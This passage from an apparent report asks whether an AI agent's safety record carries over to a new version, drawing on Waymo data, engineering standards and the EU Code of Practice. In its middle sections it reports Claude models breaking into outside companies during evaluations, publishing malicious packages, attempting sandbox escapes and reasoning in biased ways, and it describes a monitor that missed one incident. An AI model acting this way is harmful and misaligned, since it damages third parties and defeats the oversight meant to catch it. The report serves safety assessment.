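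California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill put at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the state would probably never receive a report about a single customer's lost database.

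The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. Outsiders can expect an annual summary, but none had been published as of early December 2026. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates. The text of the law on Counsel Stack requires the Office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. N's developer should therefore not expect either scheme to provide a failure rate for rival agents.

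### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates and is missing from federal crash reports. Its latest analysis compares crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with a human benchmark built from police reports and mileage data for the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
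|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 3, 183 and 80). The calculation uses the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put limits on a count of rare events, and treats the human rate as known.

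Waymo has so few serious crashes that missing even a few can substantially change its measured rate. It classifies a crash as serious based on the police report and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, Waymo's rate would double and the reduction would fall to 90%, which would still be a large advantage.

The overall 82% reduction in injury crashes pools five areas. Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between them, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, and the overall figure depends on where Waymo drove. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes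 are down only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo also pools all its software and hardware versions. It argues that splitting the miles would leave too little data in each part, that recent miles dominate the total, and that safety researchers have long pooled data from different manufacturers when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service, but it gives little information about the newest release. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at its average rate it would expect about 0.5 serious crashes in that period. If a release in April had doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would have been about one, and nobody could have detected the increase. The record also reflects the whole service, including the remote staff who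 respond to cars' requests for help in confusing situations.

Some critics think the human benchmark makes Waymo look safer than it is. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for an estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table show reductions at least as large without any such correction, so the result doesn't depend on it. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The study found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers of recent car models, who are safer than drivers in general.

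Another objection, from analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's miles come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day and that its cities get hardly any snow. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the streets Waymo already serves, but weaker evidence about cities with snowy winters, such as Minneapolis.

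Waymo and its critics mostly agree that nobody has enough data on deaths yet. Philip Koopman, a researcher on driverless car safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will need about a billion miles. In the meantime, Waymo offers indirect evidence from simulations based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

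Lin and colleagues note that the operator has the fullest data but also an interest in the result. Waymo lets anyone download its data, and the IIHS study gives a partial check, though it had to take its mileage from Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. Crashes that people would report to the police, a broader category, were down 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco, and they were 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

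### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

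In each case, the model's exercise was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of customer data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

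The search had missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own practice target, tried eight times to quit, and then attacked an outsider's machine. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

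Victims' complaints would have been a poor substitute for these searches. Anthropic tried to contact the first three victims, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. A developer that relied on customers to report severe events could have had none on record at that point. Anthropic's own monitoring was also limited. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. A developer that reviews one transcript in 20 can catch at most 5% of events that way.

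The wide search found all four known incidents, which gives a 95% lower bound on its detection rate of 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. This bound assumes that any unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones, which is generous because similar searches had found the known ones in the first place. The use of Claude as the reviewer is another reason for doubt. When Anthropic tested a different monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

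Anthropic also changed its explanation of the causes. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Full transcripts are worth keeping because an incident log with only the July explanation would now be misleading. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The four incidents are not a complete list for Claude, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate one from its own tests in August.

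The rate these numbers give depends on which runs are in the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million, counting the fourth incident, is one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened. The right denominator is the number of runs in which the internet was open and the model had some reason to look for a target there.

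Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks outsiders in ordinary use, because in the evaluations people had told the models to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products. Anthropic notes that such exercises also reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. It later found that the filters released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the separate filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its testing before release had not revealed that the models would behave this way at all.

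The evaluations can still inform a claim about ordinary use if the assessor splits the rate into parts. The rate of such attacks per task is roughly the chance that a task leads the model into a similar situation, times the chance that the model then takes a severely harmful action, times the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results help estimate the second factor, although Anthropic is cautious about how far they apply outside a simulation. If N behaved like the newer models, one task in 10,000 led it into such a situation, and the safeguards missed one attempt in ten, N would cause 0.3 severe events per 100,000 tasks, almost a third of what its claim allows. Tests can estimate the second and third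 factors, but to estimate the first, the developer needs logs of what customers ask the agent to do and what access they give it, including in tasks where nothing goes wrong.

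## Judging whether the new system is similar enough

Even after a correction for missed events, P's 10 million tasks support a claim about N only if whatever kept P's customers safe still protects them when they switch to N.

### What has to stay the same

An assessor can start by asking why P's record is clean. Perhaps P rarely tried anything dangerous, or a filter blocked the dangerous commands it did try, or customers gave it only work in which little could go wrong. The record would look the same in each case, but retraining could make the agent try dangerous things more often, a new filter could let more commands through, and harder work could expose the agent to dangers P never faced.

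P's record therefore carries over to N if N's failures have the same causes as P's, N works under the same or milder conditions, N has the same safeguards, and N has no new capability that creates a new way to cause harm. European and US rules define a similar system in their own ways, but an assessor who wants to predict harm needs all four to be true.

None of them concerns how alike the two products look. N could share P's name, interface and benchmark scores but run on a model that was trained differently. It could also have a new name and interface but run on P's model unchanged, in which case most of the record might still apply to N.

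Logs of near misses can help a developer learn why P's record is clean. Suppose that over P's 10 million tasks, a filter blocked 500 commands that would have destroyed customer data. Without the filter, P would have caused five severe events per 100,000 tasks, five times what N's claim allows. The clean record is therefore evidence about P and the filter together. If N uses a different filter, the developer needs evidence about that filter, or evidence that N issues such commands far less often than P did.

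Which conditions are milder also depends on the cause of failure. Short jobs are milder than long ones if an agent's mistakes build up over time, but not if most mistakes happen in the first few minutes, before the agent has learned how the customer's system works.

### Three records that did not carry over

Software that works well in one system can fail in another if the conditions of use differ. On its first flight, in June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 tracked its position and motion with a unit running software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had just shut down for the same reason. The rocket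 swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

The official inquiry, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected because they thought the value had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. Another hundred Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about the fault, since none of them could have triggered it. Investigators reproduced the failure by running the software on data from the Ariane 5 flight. A simulation using the planned flight path could have revealed the fault before launch.

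The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, removed a safeguard. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks that cut off the beam if the machine was wrongly set up, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. In their detailed 1993 investigation, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe how a physicist later found one of the deadly faults in the Therac-20's software as well, where it had only blown fuses. Counting injuries would not have revealed the fault in the older software, but counting blown fuses might have given a warning.

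The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

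Boeing had certified the MAX as a derivative of the earlier 737s. Their decades of service were good evidence about the parts that had not changed, but no evidence about MCAS. Even Boeing's early analysis of MCAS went out of date during development, when the company increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A safety record can apply to only some parts of a new system, so an assessor should compare P and N function by function.

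### Proven in use

Safety engineers have formal rules for reusing a component based on its operating record. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as the controls that shut down an overheating chemical reactor. It normally requires particular development methods, but it also accepts components that are "proven in use". ISO 26262 offers a similar route for cars. DO-178C, the main guidance on aircraft software, uses the term "service history" for the same idea.

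IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule to set how much failure-free use it requires. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, works through SIL 2, where a continuously running function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The standard's table requires 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. Either amount is enough to show a rate below one failure in 10 million hours. That is ten times stricter than the SIL 2 limit, possibly because each component is only one part of a safety function.

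ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which reduces the 30 million hours to 12 million for the same failure rate. At that level, N would need about 120,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000. The lower figure comes from accepting a greater chance of being wrong, not from the system being safer.

DO-178C sets no figure for how much service history is needed. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain that developers agree the amount with the authority case by case. They contrast this with ED-153, a European guideline for air traffic software, which requires a year without failure (8,760 hours) at its second-highest level and six months at the level below. By the 3/n rule, a year without failure establishes only that the software fails less than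 about once in 2,900 hours. ED-153's required periods are based on engineering judgement, and it doesn't accept service history at its highest level.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) requires a user to have, in addition to operating hours, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and records of every firmware revision. ISO (2012) outlines an example of a proven-in-use argument in which the analysis of changes comes before the target values.

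Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set stricter conditions. Failure detection must be perfect, no unnoticed factor may affect the results, and the inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. They use the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode to show why "very similar" is not enough. A certain combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail each time it occurs, even if it has a long record without failures.

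They also give an example of an unnoticed factor. One developer assured assessors that its program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Taken literally, the requirement of identical inputs would rule out almost any record of an AI agent, because customers hardly ever repeat a whole session word for word. Ladkin and Littlewood acknowledge that even for an ordinary operating system, they don't know how anyone could demonstrate it. A more practical approach is to estimate what share of the new use falls outside the old record. If that share is u, then:

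N's rate = (1 − u) × rate on familiar tasks + u × rate on unfamiliar tasks

An assessor who knows nothing about the unfamiliar tasks has to allow for N failing all of them. P's record alone could then support the claim about N only if fewer than one task in 100,000 were unfamiliar. Otherwise the developer has to test N on the unfamiliar tasks directly.

Even when the use stays the same, a change to the software usually voids the credit. Software fails when an input reaches a fault, not because it wears out, and the same input in the same state will cause the same failure again. A small edit can add a fault or let inputs reach one that was already there, and hours of running the old code are no evidence against either. Mutuel and colleagues explain that any adaptation of aircraft software to new hardware may invalidate the history before the change. Parts of a program that were inactive get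 no credit, and the developer must show that they will stay inactive in the new setting.

These requirements are hard to meet. Mutuel and colleagues drew decision diagrams based on current aviation guidance and found that most paths led to discarding the service history. IEC's technical specification on reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't accept software service history for its most critical systems.

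A company that builds an AI product on another company's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that this undermines the assumption that a developer can freeze a system once it has been assessed. A year-long record of "P" may therefore cover several models, and the developer may not know when one replaced another.

### How far behaviour carries over between AI versions

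By the logic of these standards, P's record does not count as evidence in N's favour, because further training can change a model's behaviour in any situation. This may be too strict, since models trained by one company on similar data with similar methods could behave alike even if their weights differ. Experiments on successive models give some idea of how often such models behave alike.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how much a small change to a model can matter. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave malicious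 advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Two comparisons suggest that the change depended on the assistant deceiving the user. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, where the assistant was not deceiving anyone. A developer who compared only the subject matter of the training data would have missed this difference.

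In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was absent. A long clean record without the phrase would tell us nothing about how such a model behaves with it. Betley and colleagues chose harmful training data on purpose, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried. Their result is a reason to examine what N's new training rewarded, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary updates go wrong.

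Anthropic found a related effect with reward hacking, a kind of misbehaviour that does arise in ordinary training. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. Anthropic deliberately encouraged this when training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, then put the variant in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the regular Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did.

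Anthropic's simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident also revealed differences between the production models. An AI auditor set up a hacking exercise that the model could not solve within the rules. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test, models received ordinary programming work that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in.

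| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Version numbers are a poor guide to these changes. In the hacking exercise, the step from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 made almost no difference, while the apparently small step from Mythos 5 to 5.1 cut the rate from 82% to 33%. A new release can also raise it, as Opus 4.8 did in the same test.

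Knowing which models did well in the hacking exercise also doesn't help predict which ones stayed in the sandbox, because the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer who showed that N was safer than P in one of these tests would have little reason to assume that N was also safer in the other.

Anthropic thinks the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely the tests rank the models. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successor, based on 150 runs, is too large to be chance, but the two-percentage-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is not meaningful.

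A trait can get worse and then better across versions within the same model family. In its incidents, Anthropic had found models reading evidence in a slanted way, and it scored this biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 2.4 for Mythos Preview, 4 for Mythos 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1, so anyone who had judged Mythos 5 by its predecessor would have been too optimistic. A list of the intended changes between versions would not have shown the shift, because Anthropic had not been tracking this trait closely.

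Two training snapshots of one model can also differ. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 on the same scale early in the last stage of its training and 1.7 near the end. If N's developer runs its tests on an early snapshot, it needs an argument that the results apply to the version customers receive.

### Replaying old material through the new model

A bridging test runs the source and target systems on the same material, so that a difference in results is more likely to reflect a difference between the systems. The comparison of new and old models on 40 simulated workplaces was one such test. Another starts the new model from the points where an older model went wrong.

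Anthropic did this with the records of its incidents. It gave several models the transcript up to just before the harmful action and let each produce the next turn. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 avoided the harmful action in about 23% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But in the transcript of the internal research model, Opus 5 almost never avoided it. Tested on only one of these transcripts, Opus 5 would have looked either completely safe or very unsafe. The method is also artificial, because each model continues a plan that another model made, and for only one turn.

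Transcripts of incidents show how a model behaves in rare and extreme situations. To predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed a broad sample of past ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. After the release, the researchers tested their predictions by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

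The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. They compared the method with OpenAI's usual test of challenging prompts, which consists of conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among the categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of these, and the challenging prompts did so for 7, about as many as expected by chance.

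The researchers also tested the simplest form of the argument from P's record, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay exactly as common as it was with the previous model. The replays came closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but they were no more accurate on average. Their advantage was in categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 11 of these, and the replays came closer in 8. The old record was therefore a good guide when rates had changed little, and the replays helped to identify where they had changed more.

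The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If a prediction of one severe event per million tasks for N were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about two per 100,000, double the limit in N's claim.

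Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the environment had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main mismatch. Their analysis also suggests that recent conversations are better to use than older ones, because rates of misbehaviour often drifted within the life of a single model.

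Models also rarely recognise replays as tests, an advantage over conventional tests. When asked whether a conversation was a test or real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would have less opportunity to do so in a replay.

A coding agent such as N is harder to replay than a chatbot, because its next step depends on the responses of tools such as files, databases and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They asked a third model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one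 in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

The researchers estimated that their audit could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about three in 100,000 cases, which is three times the rate N's claim allows. To detect rarer misbehaviour, they suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance.

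N's developer could do this with P's logs. Suppose 50,000 of P's 10 million tasks reached a point where a single command could have destroyed or leaked customer data. If N takes over at each of these points and never does harm, the 95% upper bound is 3/50,000, or six in 100,000 per dangerous point. Only one task in 200 reaches such a point, so the bound per task is three in 10 million. Replaying all 10 million tasks would give the same bound but take 200 times as many replays.

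The calculation assumes that every dangerous point can be identified from the logs and that N reaches such points no more often than P did. A more capable agent might reach them ten times as often, which would raise the bound to three in a million. N might also find dangers that P never encountered. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it discovered the real company with the same name. A replay that starts from P's history and ends after N's next action can't show what N would do if it kept trying for hours.

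### Comparing P and N

An assessor can put these comparisons in a table, with one row for each reason the record might not apply to the new system. Suppose the developer made N by training P's model further on long programming jobs. N works for the same customers with the same command filter, but it can also manage their cloud accounts (the rented servers that hold their data and software) and will do so in about 10% of its tasks.

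| What to compare | P | N | Does P's record carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of failure | Original training | Further training, scored by automatic tests | Only if replays show no change and the scoring doesn't reward cheating |
| Conditions of use | Jobs of up to an hour | The same, except for longer cloud jobs | Yes for the short jobs, no for the cloud jobs |
| Safeguards | Command filter | The same filter | Yes, if it also catches the commands N tends to use |
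| Human oversight | Customers read most changes | Customers may read fewer as they come to trust the agent | Uncertain until there are logs from N's first weeks |
| New capabilities | No access to cloud accounts | Can create and delete whole servers | No |

A single similarity score would be misleading. Matching P on four rows out of five doesn't make N 80% as safe, because the new capability alone could cause enough severe events to make the safety claim false. The table is more useful for deciding what to test.

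Suppose the replays and early logs settle the doubts about the 90% of tasks that resemble P's. With a 30% detection rate, P's record puts the upper bound for those tasks at one severe event per million. They therefore contribute at most 0.9 of the ten events per million that N's claim allows, which leaves 9.1 for the cloud jobs. Because cloud jobs are only a tenth of all tasks, their own rate can be as high as 91 per million. The developer can show that it is no higher with about 33,000 clean cloud jobs, instead of 300,000 clean tasks of all kinds. Since the result combines two 95% bounds, it holds with at least 90% confidence.

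N doesn't have to match P exactly for this to work. If N's rate on the familiar tasks could be three times P's bound, about 41,000 clean cloud jobs would be enough. If it could be ten times P's bound, the developer would need 300,000, and P's record would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

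## How European and US rules define similar enough

Comparing N with P row by row takes a lot of testing, and the result holds for only one claim. A regulator needs a more general rule for when a developer may skip some checks because an earlier product has already passed them. The EU introduced such a rule for the most advanced AI models in 2025. The US has had one for medical devices since 1976, long enough for researchers to see what can result from a long series of comparisons.

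### The European test

The EU's rule is in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers who sign the Code must assess at least these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; mass manipulation; and humans losing control of a model. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model can meet it for biological attacks but not for cyberattacks.

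The developer first needs an older model to compare with, a "safe reference model". It must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes this only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
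3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

1. The developer has looked for ways the model could cause the harm and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
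3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

The developer must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to get independent evaluators to assess it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can skip the report's six-monthly updates too. It must still run its own evaluations, monitor the model in use, report serious incidents, and justify to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions.

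METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write the rule into its policy. The draft lets the developer run lighter evaluations on a qualifying model, an exemption the Code doesn't list. METR warns that the draft may not fully follow the Code.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every check it skipped. Other duties continue in the meantime. For example, a serious incident involving P could require the developer to update N's report, because the Code treats a reference model as a "similar model". If the developer then found N's own risk unacceptable, it would have to restrict N, withdraw it or add safeguards. Otherwise N could stay on sale, and at a million tasks a month it would complete 6 million before the six-month deadline.

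### Applying the test to P and N

Suppose the model behind P has had a full assessment and qualifies as a reference. N's model would probably still not count as similar enough for cyberattacks and loss of control, because N can manage cloud accounts. That creates new scenarios, such as an agent renting servers to run copies of itself. The Code calls access to tools an "affordance", and the third condition's list of differences omits affordances, so the developer would have to catch this change as a new scenario or under "other reasonable grounds". METR's draft is stricter on this point because it adds differences in deployment to the list.

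N's benchmark scores would also be a problem. The developer trained N to handle longer jobs, so it should score higher than P on general capabilities, and those scores count for every risk. N could therefore fail even for biological attacks, unless the developer showed that the improvement was minor and made no material difference to that risk. A cheaper, weaker version of P with the same safeguards would be much more likely to pass.

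Passing the test wouldn't support the claim that N causes fewer than one severe event per 100,000 tasks, because a leak of one customer's data is far too small to be a systemic risk. N's developer would also be relying on an earlier assessment of P, and P's 10 million clean tasks would have almost no effect on the result. A bad record in use could disqualify P as a reference, but a good one wouldn't help N pass.

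### Weak points in the test

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one, but that success on the simplified task is only a weak sign of danger. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which section of code contains a planted flaw, help that no real target would give. They add that a saturated test, on which models already score near the maximum, can hardly measure further improvement. The benchmark condition is therefore most convincing when the new model scores close to zero. If P and N both score 98%, N could still be far more dangerous than P.

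Random error can also hide a difference. Suppose P answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. If the two models' errors are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of almost ten percentage points, so N could be several points better than P and still score the same. A developer that took the safety margin seriously would accept N only if it scored about ten points lower than P, or would use a much longer benchmark. Reducing the uncertainty to one point would take more than 18,000 questions.

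The allowance for minor increases is hard to apply because a small gain on each step can matter a great deal over a long task. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 93% per step, it completes 23%. Many developers would call an improvement of three percentage points minor, but here it almost doubles the attack's success rate.

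Capability scores are also a poor guide to what a model tends to do. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than the more capable Opus 4.6 in both the hacking exercise and the sandbox. The third condition covers tendencies, but only if the developer knows of a difference, so the result depends on how hard the developer has looked for one.

Models from before the Code can serve as references without any assessment. Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, gives a reason for concern about this in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). He recalls that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before the document describing its safety tests, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests had come first. Models released before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's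 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, a developer could use a reference model that doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements. This loophole matters less as capabilities rise, because it only covers new models that are no more capable than one from mid-2025. That excludes the leading models of late 2026, though not every small, cheap one.

A rival's model makes a poor reference because the developer can see so little of it. Published results are of limited help. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare between companies, which use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The developer could run its own benchmarks on the rival's public product, but it might not know which hidden filters made that product acceptable. A developer that knows less about the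 rival's model also has fewer "known differences" to declare. The required safety margin is supposed to correct for this ignorance, but a developer that applied it strictly could rarely use a rival's model.

### The case for the rule

Campos describes a company that trains three models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and it gives the other two similar safeguards, they will need little extra work. Most of the effort then goes into the model most likely to be dangerous.

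This makes good sense for misuse. If the strongest model gives a would-be terrorist no useful help with a pathogen, a weaker one with the same safeguards is unlikely to give more. The reasoning is less secure for loss of control, because the harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

Outside evaluators are also scarce. The Code has an exemption for developers who search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Repeating a full outside evaluation for every small variant would take evaluators away from new and more capable models. EU law also requires regulators to keep burdens proportionate. Mougan and colleagues explain that an evaluation isn't legally necessary if a less burdensome one would be equally effective. They recommend starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, show saturation or suggest a higher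 risk. Appendix 2 would be easier to defend if a saturated benchmark automatically disqualified a model from the exemption for similar models.

### Use and guidance so far

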